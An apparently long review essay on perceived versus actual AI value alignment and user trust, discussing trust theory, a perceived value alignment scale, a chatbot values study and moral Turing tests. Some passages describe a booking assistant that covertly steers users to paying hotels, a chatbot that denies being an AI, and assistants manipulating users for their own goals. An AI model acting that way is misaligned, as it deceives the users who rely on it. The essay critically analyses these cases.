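# Perceived and actual value alignment of AI systems, and what the gap does to user trust

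## What it means to trust an AI to share one's values

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with what people consider important. Engineers work on the system's behaviour. Users have to decide whether to give it a task, and they usually decide partly by whether it seems to pursue the goals they would pursue themselves. That impression comes from whatever behaviour they have happened to see. It can be too favourable or too harsh, and they will then trust the system too much or too little.

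*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of a digital assistant that handles an academic's correspondence while the academic is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The academic values consistency and has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in the academic's name, citing the academic's rules. The assistant has the information and the precedents but lacks the values behind them. The academic would have granted this request because, in an emergency this severe, care for the student outweighs the rule.

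The precedents could not have supplied those values. Hegemann and colleagues distinguish values from goals and preferences. Values are general principles that a person ranks against one another and applies across situations, goals are the concrete ends a person pursues in a particular task, and preferences are rankings of the options at hand. Different sets of values can lie behind the same goal, so an observer cannot always infer the values from the goal. A file of past refusals could come from an academic who puts rules above everything or from one who puts them only above ordinary inconvenience. The two would act differently only in a serious enough emergency. Until then, the assistant might answer every email as the academic would, which would give the academic good reason to leave it in charge.

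### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The usual definition of trust comes from a paper on organisations, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trusting someone is different from being able to predict what they will do. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they won't make themselves vulnerable by bringing any. Trust also differs from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if he knows that a powerful manager will punish the colleague for harming him.

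Trust is the truster's attitude towards another party, whose trustworthiness Mayer and colleagues break into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability covers the skills that give a party influence in a specific domain, so a person may trust an engineer with an analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, which would not normally include seeking profit at all costs. Mayer and colleagues argue that the three can vary separately, and give the example of a would-be mentor who is undoubtedly skilled and honest but has no attachment to the junior employee. The employee might well hesitate to confess a mistake, because the mentor could use the information for the company's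 good and at the employee's expense.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, brought these ideas to machines such as autopilots and process controllers. They define trust a little differently, as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they place that attitude in a sequence: beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances permit. Use is what they call reliance. The two can part company. An operator may trust a controller and have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it costs more effort than it saves. Equally, a clerk whose employer has removed the alternative will rely on software that he does not trust at all. A measurement of reliance is therefore weak evidence of trust unless the person had a real choice. (Philosophers often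 use "reliance" for something else, namely counting on regular behaviour without any thought of motives. Here the word keeps Lee and See's sense.)

Lee and See argue that trust matters when a person cannot fully understand the machine and when a situation arises that procedures do not cover. They call the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities calibration. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds those capabilities, leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

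Two more of their terms, resolution and specificity, matter as much as calibration but appear less often. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability; someone with poor resolution trusts a mediocre system about as much as an excellent one. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions, or to particular moments and circumstances, rather than to the system as a whole. The academic's trust in the assistant could have been about right for the mail overall but badly wrong for emergencies.

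Lee and See compared trust with the automation's capability, which was reasonable for an autopilot. They also allowed for something like motive. Their three bases of trust are performance, process and purpose, which correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence. But purpose here concerns the designer's intent, including why the automation was built and whether the operator is using it as intended. A system that plans its own steps to fulfil a loosely worded request has more room to act in ways nobody intended, so users can overtrust what it aims at as well as what it can do.

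### Competence trust and alignment trust

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, draw this line explicitly. Competence trust is the expectation that a system has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the expectation that it accords with the user's values and interests; it takes in both the benevolence and the integrity of the older model. Each kind can have two targets, the assistant and its developer. A trustworthy assistant, on this account, is capable and aligned, and behind it must stand a developer with the competence to make it capable and with the competence, motives and commitments to make it aligned. (All six of these researchers worked at Google, which develops such assistants, so it is to their credit that they put developers' motives on the list.)

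Alignment trust can go wrong by accident or by design. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that its developers trained further on posts from a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their ailments. Its advice sounds compelling but is unsafe, which nobody intended. They also imagine an assistant that a user regards as something like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, when the developer has deliberately built it to favour hotels and airlines that paid for access.

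The medical case shows that the line between competence and alignment is less sharp than the definitions suggest, since the failure could as easily be described as a lack of medical knowledge. The refused extension raises the same doubt, because the assistant acted on the wrong priorities when it lacked the ability to work out what the academic cared about. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the system became more skilled at what it already does. A more skilled booking assistant would steer users more effectively to the hotels that pay, so its failure is one of alignment. A more skilled version of the refusing assistant would write better refusals, but greater skill at reading people might have prevented the refusal. In practice, a user who sees only the bad email will have trouble saying which kind of trust it should lower.

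Manzini and colleagues distinguish two senses in which trust in an assistant's alignment can be justified. In the first, the user's evidence supports the belief that the assistant is trustworthy. In the second, the assistant really is trustworthy. They argue that the second is what ultimately matters, but users have only their evidence to go on, so the paper proposes giving them better evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance. The academic who left the assistant in charge after months of faultless replies was not careless, and had trust that was justified in the first sense but not the second. Advising users to think harder before they trust can therefore do only so much, because the flaw may lie in evidence that more thought would not improve.

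### Whether trusting a machine is a category error

Some philosophers hold that it is a category error to speak of trusting a machine. On their view, to trust someone is to expect something of that person's goodwill or commitments, and to be open to betrayal. Machines have no goodwill and make no commitments, so people can only rely on them, as they would on a shelf, by counting on them to behave regularly.

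Manzini and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed and tested it, who do have motives and can betray. This seems right, but it doesn't help when a system departs from what its developers intended. The second is that many people know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust, which leaves them vulnerable. This shows that the attitude exists, but not that it is fitting, which is what the objectors deny. The third is that AI systems are too opaque and variable for mere reliance, which requires law-like regularity, and that uncertainty is an essential part of trust. But uncertainty is not enough for trust, since the weather is also uncertain and nobody thinks it has obligations to them. Manzini and colleagues also concede much of the objection, granting that trust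 which assumes inner states and motives in the machine may be an error, and that an AI system cannot truly betray anyone.

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024) pose a dilemma. Either only full agents can be trustworthy, in which case "trustworthy AI" is nonsense, or trustworthiness is just reliability, in which case a good hammer is trustworthy too. They try to resolve this by drawing on the trust that people place in institutions. They treat an AI system as part of the institution that uses it, and call it trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both. Their account covers only systems that inform decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, which excludes a holiday-booking assistant. Deciding on a request for a thesis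 extension is much like this, and the assistant failed the second condition because its reply did not vary with the severity of the emergency, which was a morally important fact.

This dispute has limited bearing on the study of what users do. Mayer and colleagues require only that the truster *perceive* the other party as acting with volition. A user who is willing to be vulnerable to an assistant because he expects it to act well by him has the attitude that the experiments try to measure, whether or not philosophers would accept it as trust. The objection still matters for assigning responsibility, because if the booking assistant cheats a customer, it is the company that has broken the customer's trust.

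### Perceived alignment, actual alignment, and aligned with whom

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of work from two AI ethics conferences, notes that researchers use "trustworthiness" sometimes for an objective attribute of a system and sometimes for a person's perception of that attribute. "Alignment" can be ambiguous in the same way. Actual alignment is how far a system's behaviour matches some stated standard across all the situations it may encounter. Perceived alignment is how far a user believes, from what they have observed, that the system acts in line with their values, goals and preferences.

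Users have direct access only to perceived alignment. Hegemann and colleagues, who built a questionnaire to measure it, explain that users cannot see a system's internal objectives and must judge by its behaviour. They also argue that perceived alignment usefully complements tests of particular tasks, because it generalises beyond the situations that have been tested. This argument needs some care, because although users carry their judgement of a system into new situations, a questionnaire given to them cannot show whether the system will still behave well there.

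Actual alignment, for its part, needs a standard, and there is more than one candidate. Hegemann and colleagues showed some of their participants a care robot that enforces health goals set by its purchaser against the will of the person it looks after. The purchaser may find it well aligned. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat alignment for this reason as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An aligned assistant, they argue, does not disproportionately favour one party at another's expense, and they list the ways of failing:

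- It may favour the agent over the user or over society, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the agent's own goals.
- It may favour the user over society, as when it allows the user to dominate other people.
- It may favour the developer over the user or over society.
- It may favour society over the user, by limiting the user's freedom too far for a collective goal such as national security.
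- It may simply harm the user, or simply harm society, to nobody's benefit.

What counts as disproportionate depends on broader principles of justice and rights, about which people disagree, so the list classifies disputes more than it resolves them. It does show that "the assistant shares my values" and "the assistant behaves well" are different claims. A user who wants help writing a cruel letter may consider an assistant perfectly aligned if it complies and badly misaligned if it refuses, although shared moral norms would support the opposite judgments.

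Of these conflicts, the one between developer and user affects trust most directly, because the user is poorly placed to detect it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) takes up this conflict from Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who call it "Type 4 misalignment" and say the usual framings of the alignment problem have tended to leave it out. Lange points out that users cannot see the training data, the evaluations or the plans for revision, so they cannot check whose interests a system serves. The developer can also change the system's behaviour, persona or memory at any time, so a user's earlier impression of its alignment may no longer be accurate.

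Lange treats the developer as a fiduciary, which in law is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's interests and owes that person loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Discretion alone does not create the duty, since employers have discretion over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries. The duty arises, he argues, because a developer who builds an assistant to appear attentive and concerned for the user has in effect undertaken to act for the user and invited the user to depend on it. On this view, a developer can wrong users without harming them, for instance by letting a retention target influence the advice they receive. The argument is strongest for companions and for assistants that people use over months. Lange does not extend it to models that users download and run themselves, and lawyers still debate the broader proposal to treat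 digital services as fiduciaries of their users' information. Even so, he defines alignment trust in a developer fairly precisely, as the expectation of loyalty.

### When perception and reality come apart

Measured against a given standard, such as the user's own values and interests, an AI system's perceived and actual alignment can each be high or low. When the two match, the user's trust may be calibrated. A passenger who sees a self-driving car wait for oncoming traffic before turning left is right to think well of it if it drives just as carefully on roads the passenger has never seen. A chatbot that voices openly hostile ideas is misaligned and appears misaligned, and most people will stop listening to it.

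The booking assistant has high perceived alignment but low actual alignment. The user likes the hotels it suggests and never sees the better ones it passed over, so further use doesn't correct the user's trust and may well deepen it.

A different harm arises when people perceive an AI system as less aligned with their values than it is. Manzini and colleagues worry that people who refuse assistants that would serve them well will lose help with education or work, or even access to healthcare and government benefits where an assistant controls that access. They expect this distrust to be concentrated in certain groups, such as older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off. It also tends to last, because people who will not use a system gain no experience of it that could change their minds. Both errors therefore keep people from evidence that could correct them, but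 the harm they do can differ greatly.

### A threshold for delegation

A worked illustration, with invented numbers, shows how large. Suppose that a user can hand a task to an assistant or leave it undone, and that leaving it undone is worth nothing either way. If the assistant behaves well the user gains *B*. If it behaves badly, for whatever reason, the user loses *L*. Let *p* be the probability that it behaves well. The expected result of delegating is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only when

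*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a bad outcome does as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is one half, and even a modestly aligned assistant is worth using. Now suppose the benefit *B* is 5 and the loss *L* is 500, which might be roughly right for an email that saves a few minutes if it goes well and damages a student's career if it goes badly. The threshold rises to 500/505, or about 0.990.

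A user who believes that *p* is 0.997 will delegate, and expects to gain about 3.5 per task. If *p* is really 0.97, the user loses about 10 per task on average. This error of less than three percentage points is hard to notice, because an assistant with a *p* of 0.97 has about a 54 per cent chance of completing twenty tasks without a fault, if its failures are independent. When the stakes are this lopsided, an impression that the assistant is "very well aligned" is far too coarse a basis for deciding whether to delegate, and the user needs something closer to Lee and See's resolution.

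The threshold governs reliance and does not define trust. The sociologist Diego Gambetta did define trust in nearly these terms, as a judgement that another person is likely enough to act to our benefit, or at least not to our detriment, for us to consider cooperating. Mayer and colleagues object that this confuses trust with cooperation, since people may also cooperate when they face no risk. The objection is fair, but Gambetta's definition describes the decision to delegate rather well.

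A single *p* also averages over routine and unusual emails. Suppose that 95 of every 100 emails are routine and that the assistant answers 99.9 per cent of these as the academic would wish. The other five are unusual, like the student's, and it gets only 42 per cent of them right. Its overall rate is again 0.97, and handing over all the mail again loses about 10 per email. Handing over only the routine mail gains about 4.5 per routine email. More specific trust, limited to routine mail, would keep that gain, while trusting the assistant less with all mail would lose it. But somebody must recognise the unusual emails before the assistant replies, and the academic delegated the mail to avoid reading it.

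## How people judge whether an AI shares their values

An academic who comes back to a week of email sent by an AI assistant can read it and ask the assistant for its reasons. The answer will probably be courteous, mention some of the academic's known views and perhaps refer to fairness to other students. Each of these is weak evidence of whether the assistant has the right priorities, and each can mislead.

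Outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether an AI shares a user's values, since they are what the user cares about. But users see only some outcomes, and they may explain away the failures they do see. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes earlier research in which people considered a human more blameworthy than an AI system for the same harmful act, and thought the human had acted more intentionally. Someone who attributes a bad result to a malfunction has no reason to change their mind about the system's aims.

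When a language model explains a decision, it generates more text, which can make the decision sound sensible without describing what produced it. Users may read the explanation to learn the model's aims, but it only gives them a second output to compare with the first, and they still can't see the process that produced the decision.

A system may also seem to understand the user, for instance by remembering a fear of heights or picking up a turn of phrase. This shows that the system has information about the user, but not how it will use that information. A booking assistant that favours hotels that pay it needs to know just as much about the user's tastes as an honest one does, because it has to find a paying hotel that the user will like.

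Moral language is persuasive partly because people who use it take a risk. A colleague who talks about fairness may be called a hypocrite if he then behaves unfairly. A language model can write the same sentences after learning them from human text, but it has no reputation among colleagues to lose.

Warmth and human likeness affect how users judge a system's other qualities. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, cite research in which users inferred human abilities from an agent's tone or appearance and so overestimated its intelligence. Appearance can also affect moral judgements. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that how uncanny a robot looked influenced both the decisions people expected of it and how they judged it as a decision-maker. Tone and appearance are poor guides to how a system will decide, and developers can train a model to be warmer or more agreeable without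 improving its advice.

### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

Until recently, researchers wrote their own questions for each study to measure the impression these cues leave, which made the results hard to compare. Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to replace those questions with a single tested questionnaire.

The researchers started with 1,429 statements from 79 existing questionnaires, which they found by searching the literature on collaboration between humans and AI, shared understanding and related topics. They reworded the statements to fit any system, using the language model Claude Sonnet 5 for much of the work, and removed those that were redundant, irrelevant or tied to one kind of interaction, which left 274. Seven researchers who had published on value alignment or scale development then rated each statement's relevance from 1 to 4, and the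 team kept the 106 statements with an average above 2.5. This cutoff was fairly low, but the later steps were stricter.

Next, about 600 people in the United States and Britain watched or read one of six scenarios and rated how much they agreed with each of the 106 statements. The scenarios featured a self-driving car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel chatbot, the care robot that overrules the person it looks after, and a chatbot that voices harmful ideas. The team discarded careless answers, leaving 518 sets of responses.

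Hegemann and colleagues analysed the answers with factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike and treats each group as reflecting one underlying impression, or factor. Choosing the number of factors is partly a matter of judgement. One standard rule gave eight and another gave six, but they settled on two because explanatory weight, on the usual measure, fell sharply from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then levelled off. They kept only statements linked strongly to one factor and weakly to the other. Fifty-six statements were dropped because they were linked too strongly to both, so the finished scale separates the two impressions more cleanly than most of the candidate statements did.

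Fifteen statements survived. The team tested them on a fresh sample of about 250 people, dropped two more, and found that the two-factor structure fitted the new answers well. Eight of the remaining thirteen statements concern *value understanding*, or whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. The other five concern *value manifestation*, or whether its actions and their results reflect what matters to the user. A short form keeps three of each:

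- Understanding: the system "understands how its actions affect me", "understands the world around us" and "knows why I prefer a certain action".
- Manifestation: the system "prefers a different outcome than I do in this context" and "led me away from what I wanted", and the user rejects its preferred action.

People answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The manifestation statements all describe failures, so the researchers reverse those answers, turning a 1 into a 5. They then average the answers within each factor, and the overall score is the mean of the two averages. No typical scores exist yet, so researchers can interpret a score such as 4.1 only by comparing it with the score of another system or an earlier version.

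An assistant can score high on one factor and low on the other. For example, it might understand that the academic would want to help the student but lack permission to grant the extension, so it would score high on understanding and low on manifestation. A competent assistant that communicates little might score the reverse.

Wording may account for part of this separation. All the understanding statements are favourable to the system and all the manifestation statements are unfavourable, and people often respond differently to praise and complaint regardless of the subject. Only one favourable manifestation statement, about being able to influence the system's decisions, survived the first analysis, and the team removed it after it fitted its factor poorly in the second sample. However, wording is unlikely to explain all of the separation, because changing a system's behaviour moved the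 two scores by very different amounts.

### What the scale says about trust, and about alignment

Hegemann and colleagues used two pairs of scenarios to test whether the scale responds to behaviour. In the first pair, a self-driving car turns left across traffic. One group of participants saw the car wait for the oncoming vehicles to stop, and another saw it take a risk. In the second pair, a travel agent chatbot has to plan a budget trip to London. One version does so, while the other picks London, Ontario, and ignores the budget.

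The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher than the risky one on manifestation, but only 0.24 higher on understanding. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the careful car would give a higher manifestation score than a randomly chosen viewer of the risky car about 72 per cent of the time. The correct travel agent scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than the mistaken one on manifestation and 0.45 higher on understanding.

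Booking the wrong London lowered perceived value alignment slightly more than dangerous driving did, although such a mistake need not reflect any difference in values. Users who see a bad result apparently either do not consider whether the system lacked skill or had the wrong priorities, or cannot tell. The scale can therefore record a competence failure as misalignment.

Perceived alignment also overlaps only partly with trust. A sample of 225 people also filled in an established questionnaire on trust in automation. Their total trust correlated with understanding at .595 and with manifestation at .637, which, when squared, means that trust shared about 35 and 41 per cent of its variation with these measures. People who thought a system was aligned with them therefore tended to trust it. But if the two questionnaires had measured a single attitude, the correlations should have been close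 to the scale's reliability, which was around .9.

Hegemann and colleagues also used a stricter check, a ratio that roughly estimates how closely two attitudes would correlate if the questionnaires measured them without error. A ratio above .85 would suggest that two measures capture the same thing. The highest was .76, between manifestation and the part of the trust questionnaire about reliability and competence. The ratio was only .48 between manifestation and the part about the developers' intentions, which is nearer to alignment trust. So the actions-and-results half of perceived value alignment is closer to competence trust than its name suggests.

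These figures support the view that perceived alignment and trust are related but distinct, though not by a wide margin. The overall score on the short form correlated with trust at .73, which means the two share about half their variation. People answered both questionnaires in one sitting, so a general liking for the system may have raised both sets of answers. The distinction also makes intuitive sense, since a passenger may believe that a learner driver has excellent priorities and still not want to be driven by him at night. The correlations do not show that perceived alignment causes trust, because people who already trust a system may also assume that it shares their values.

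The scale can't measure actual alignment, and Hegemann and colleagues do not claim that it does. Every statement in the manifestation half describes a conflict the user noticed, so a system can score well by avoiding conflicts or by hiding them. The crooked booking assistant would score high on manifestation because its satisfied customers would sincerely say that it had not led them away from what they wanted.

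The car videos show a car making the same kind of turn on two occasions. If the software was identical, so was the car's actual alignment, yet the two groups formed clearly different opinions of it from a single manoeuvre. Both groups answered sincerely, but neither had seen enough to know how the car usually drives.

### A month of conversation

Participants in those scenarios mostly judged a system that had no information about them. Yun and colleagues studied a chatbot that did. They recruited 20 people in their twenties, through personal and professional networks, to chat with "Day", a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions described a casual conversation with a good friend and did not mention values. The participants sent about 159 messages each over an average of 24 days. In some published excerpts, Day claims to live in the Pacific Northwest and denies being an AI.

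The participants also completed a standard 57-question survey of their values, such as tradition, achievement and security. Then, in a long interview, they reacted to three ways an AI had used their conversations. The researchers call these extraction, embodiment and explanation, and they call the set of exercises the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit.

For extraction, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, with the evidence behind each. On average, they rated how accurately it reflected their values at 3.95 out of 5. Several saw connections between parts of their lives that they had not noticed before. Others objected that the map exaggerated whatever they had talked about. One said that a friend who heard only about her job would form an impression only of her job. Participants were also uneasy about having told so much to something that had felt like a person, and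 17 of the 20 worried about companies building such profiles.

For embodiment, the AI answered five questions as if it were the participant. One question was about wealth, one was about community versus individual freedom, and participants wrote the other three themselves. The AI wrote four answers to each question, each based on different information. Participants rated how much each answer was "like me" from 1 to 6, without knowing which information it was based on.

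| What the AI wrote from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants could tell their own persona from its opposite, so the AI had clearly learned something about them. But the random persona, which used no information about them, still scored near the middle of the scale. Some participants explained that its answers were nice, or general enough to fit any values. Agreeable text can easily make a user feel that an assistant "sounds like me," and users should allow for that. The ratings also combined judgments of content and style. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that a response could match a person's tone while misstating their position,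 and participants commented most on style.

In the last exercise, the AI used the chats to answer the values survey on each participant's behalf and gave a reason for every answer. Its scores matched the participant's own exactly in 30 per cent of cases and came within one point in 64 per cent. Two random picks from a six-point scale would match about 17 per cent of the time and come within one point about 44 per cent of the time, so the AI did better than chance but was often wrong.

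Two participants' reactions to the same item show how little the explanations helped people tell when the AI had judged their values correctly. The item was about wanting one's country to be secure and stable, and both men had given it 5 out of 6. The AI also gave the first man 5, citing his strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school, and he was impressed by its precision. It gave the second man 2 on the grounds that he didn't think about the subject, but the subject had simply never come up in the chats. He read the explanation and decided that the AI was right.

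The second man may have learned something. People do misreport their values, and when participants compared unlabeled charts of their own survey answers and the AI's, five of the 20 preferred the AI's. One admitted that she had misread some questions, and another thought that Koreans like herself tended to choose answers in the middle. So the survey is an imperfect standard. But if users change how they describe their own values to fit a fluent explanation, their agreement is no longer an independent check on that explanation.

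By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, and seven believed that it can have them. The participants were young people from the researchers' own networks, so the results don't show how common these beliefs are. Yun and colleagues still treat them as a warning, and use "weaponized empathy" for systems that exploit an appearance of understanding to deceive or misdirect people. They call their subject perceived alignment. The AI in their study described participants' values and spoke in their voices, but never had to act on their behalf when something was at stake.

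### Judging an AI by its moral advice

Other researchers have compared AI with a shared standard of right and wrong instead of one person's values. They usually adapt the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a human's. In a moral Turing test, the questions are about morality. In a comparative version, the judge decides which answers are morally better, because otherwise a computer could fail by giving answers so good that the judge recognizes them as a computer's.

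Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test with OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why certain acts were or were not wrong, then paired the best answer on each of ten acts with GPT-4's first answer to the same question. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers then had 286 American adults compare the answers without telling them that a computer had written some of them, and only seven guessed it.

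The participants judged the writer of GPT-4's answers to be more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, and a better person, but saw no difference in compassion. Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, but their statistic mainly measures how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4, not how strongly. Averaged over the ten qualities, the typical participant preferred GPT-4 in only 1.4 more of the ten pairs than they preferred the student. When the researchers then revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, 80 per cent of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. Many cited the length and wording of the computer's answers.

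GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer, at 405 characters against 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style, as its title indicates. The study's design allows for this explanation. Almost everyone already agrees that armed robbery is wrong, so in such cases the answers differed mainly in how well they explained the verdict. High ratings for those explanations are weak evidence of how a system would judge a hard case.

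Later studies compared AI models with a human expert. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) compared GPT-4 with the newspaper's ethicist and found their advice roughly equally useful, with 57 per cent preferring the model's. These results are more impressive than outperforming undergraduates, because the dilemmas are real and sensible people disagree about them. However, readers rated the advice without learning how it turned out for anyone who followed it.

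People respond differently to advice when they know or suspect that it comes from a machine. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, found that people trusted artificial advisers less than human ones. They also trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it was based on an act's total consequences, such as advice to sacrifice one person to save five. Even people who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. This doubt came from an expectation about machines in general, so it would apply equally to an adviser that deserved more trust, though it is reasonable to doubt that one good decision will carry over to the next case. Participants in a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, expressed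 similar distrust. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and some withheld credit even when the advice matched their own thinking.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 dilemmas from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. New participants said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed who had written it. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time with davinci-002 and 71 per cent with davinci-003. In the most emotionally charged dilemmas, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones, although the preference was statistically clear only for davinci-003. Yet across all types of dilemma they agreed less with answers they *believed* an AI had written, so they could prefer an AI's moral judgement while crediting it to a human.

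Garcia and colleagues interpret this as bias against AI. Because they did not control what participants believed about who wrote each answer, people who disliked an answer may also have concluded that a machine wrote it. Style mattered here too. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten davinci-002's answers and add typing errors, participants' accuracy at guessing the source fell below 60 per cent, and in the charged dilemmas they no longer preferred the AI's answers to the human ones. But length and typing errors did not predict whether people agreed with a particular answer. Content was more closely related to agreement. People were more likely to disagree with answers containing words such as "save" and "lives", which suggest a weighing of costs and benefits.

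Garcia and colleagues published in August 2026, but the models they studied are older than GPT-4. None of these studies shows how people would rate advice from the latest systems. Newer models write better, so people may well rate their prose higher, but that is a guess.

### Why good moral prose is weak evidence of good conduct

If an AI system only gives advice, its words are most of its conduct, so people who rate the words are rating something that matters. But they usually see only one answer to each question, so they cannot tell whether the system would give the same advice if the user worded the question differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*,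 reports a study in which models tended to favour inaction, and to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when rewording the question left the situation logically identical. A reader who saw only one of those answers, with a thoughtful justification attached, could not detect the problem. Newer models may be more consistent, but a reader could not tell that from one answer either.

The inference is even weaker for a system that acts. To explain why an act is wrong, a model has to produce text that readers find reasonable. To behave well, it also has to recognise a moral question that nobody has labelled as one, and give the moral consideration enough weight against its other instructions. Hegemann and colleagues cite a test called ValueActionLens, which found discrepancies between the values that models stated and the actions they chose. The assistant that refused the thesis extension treated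 the student's request as a question about deadlines, though it might have written an excellent paragraph on compassion for students in distress if the academic had asked for one.

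## Whether shared values make people trust an AI more

Hegemann and colleagues found a correlation between perceived alignment and trust, but one may produce the other, or good performance may produce both. To find out, researchers have to vary how similar an AI's values are to a person's and see whether the person's trust changes. Several have tried, but this is difficult to do.

### Salient value similarity

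The idea that shared values produce trust comes from research on hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power. Few people can assess a reactor's safety themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who run or regulate it. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) proposed that people trust those who hold similar salient values, meaning the values that seem to matter in the situation, and that this trust makes the technology seem more beneficial and less risky. In a survey of students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener, this causal model explained the answers very well.

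Causation in the opposite direction might also explain these results. A student who already likes nuclear power may conclude that the people who run the reactors are sensible and think as he does. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) notes that most studies in his field are surveys, which give limited information about causes. He calls for experiments that test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or follows from them.

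The theory also holds that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. In another paper from 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that confidence in the authorities correlated with perceived risks and benefits only where the students felt they knew little. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, and their results contradicted it. Further analyses, which they had not planned in detail, suggested that trust matters more when people feel they have too little control over a threat. Both studies measured confidence in the authorities' competence, so the failed replication doesn't count against the claim about shared values. But it does weaken the assumption that users will rely less on trust once they know more about AI.

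Later versions of the theory separate social trust, which is based on similar values and intentions, from confidence, which is based on past performance. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, the theory holds that social trust affects confidence. If that is also true of AI, an assistant that seems to share a user's values should seem more capable than its record warrants.

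### Similar by design and similar in the user's eyes

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested whether people trust a software agent more when it shares their values. Their 89 participants, aged 22 to 32 and recruited through university mailing lists, filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Each participant then met five agents. Agent A promoted the person's two most important values, agent B the next two, and so on to agent E, which promoted the two least important.

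The participants imagined rescuing a hostage from a building. Every agent gave the same factual information, reporting traces of gunpowder and recommending protective gear. Each then added advice that expressed its assigned values. An agent built around security and self-direction, for instance, told the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let the participant choose the equipment. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

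Participants trusted an agent more when it seemed more similar to them. The rank correlation was 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in trust. When asked which agent they would take into the building, more than 72 per cent of participants picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust.

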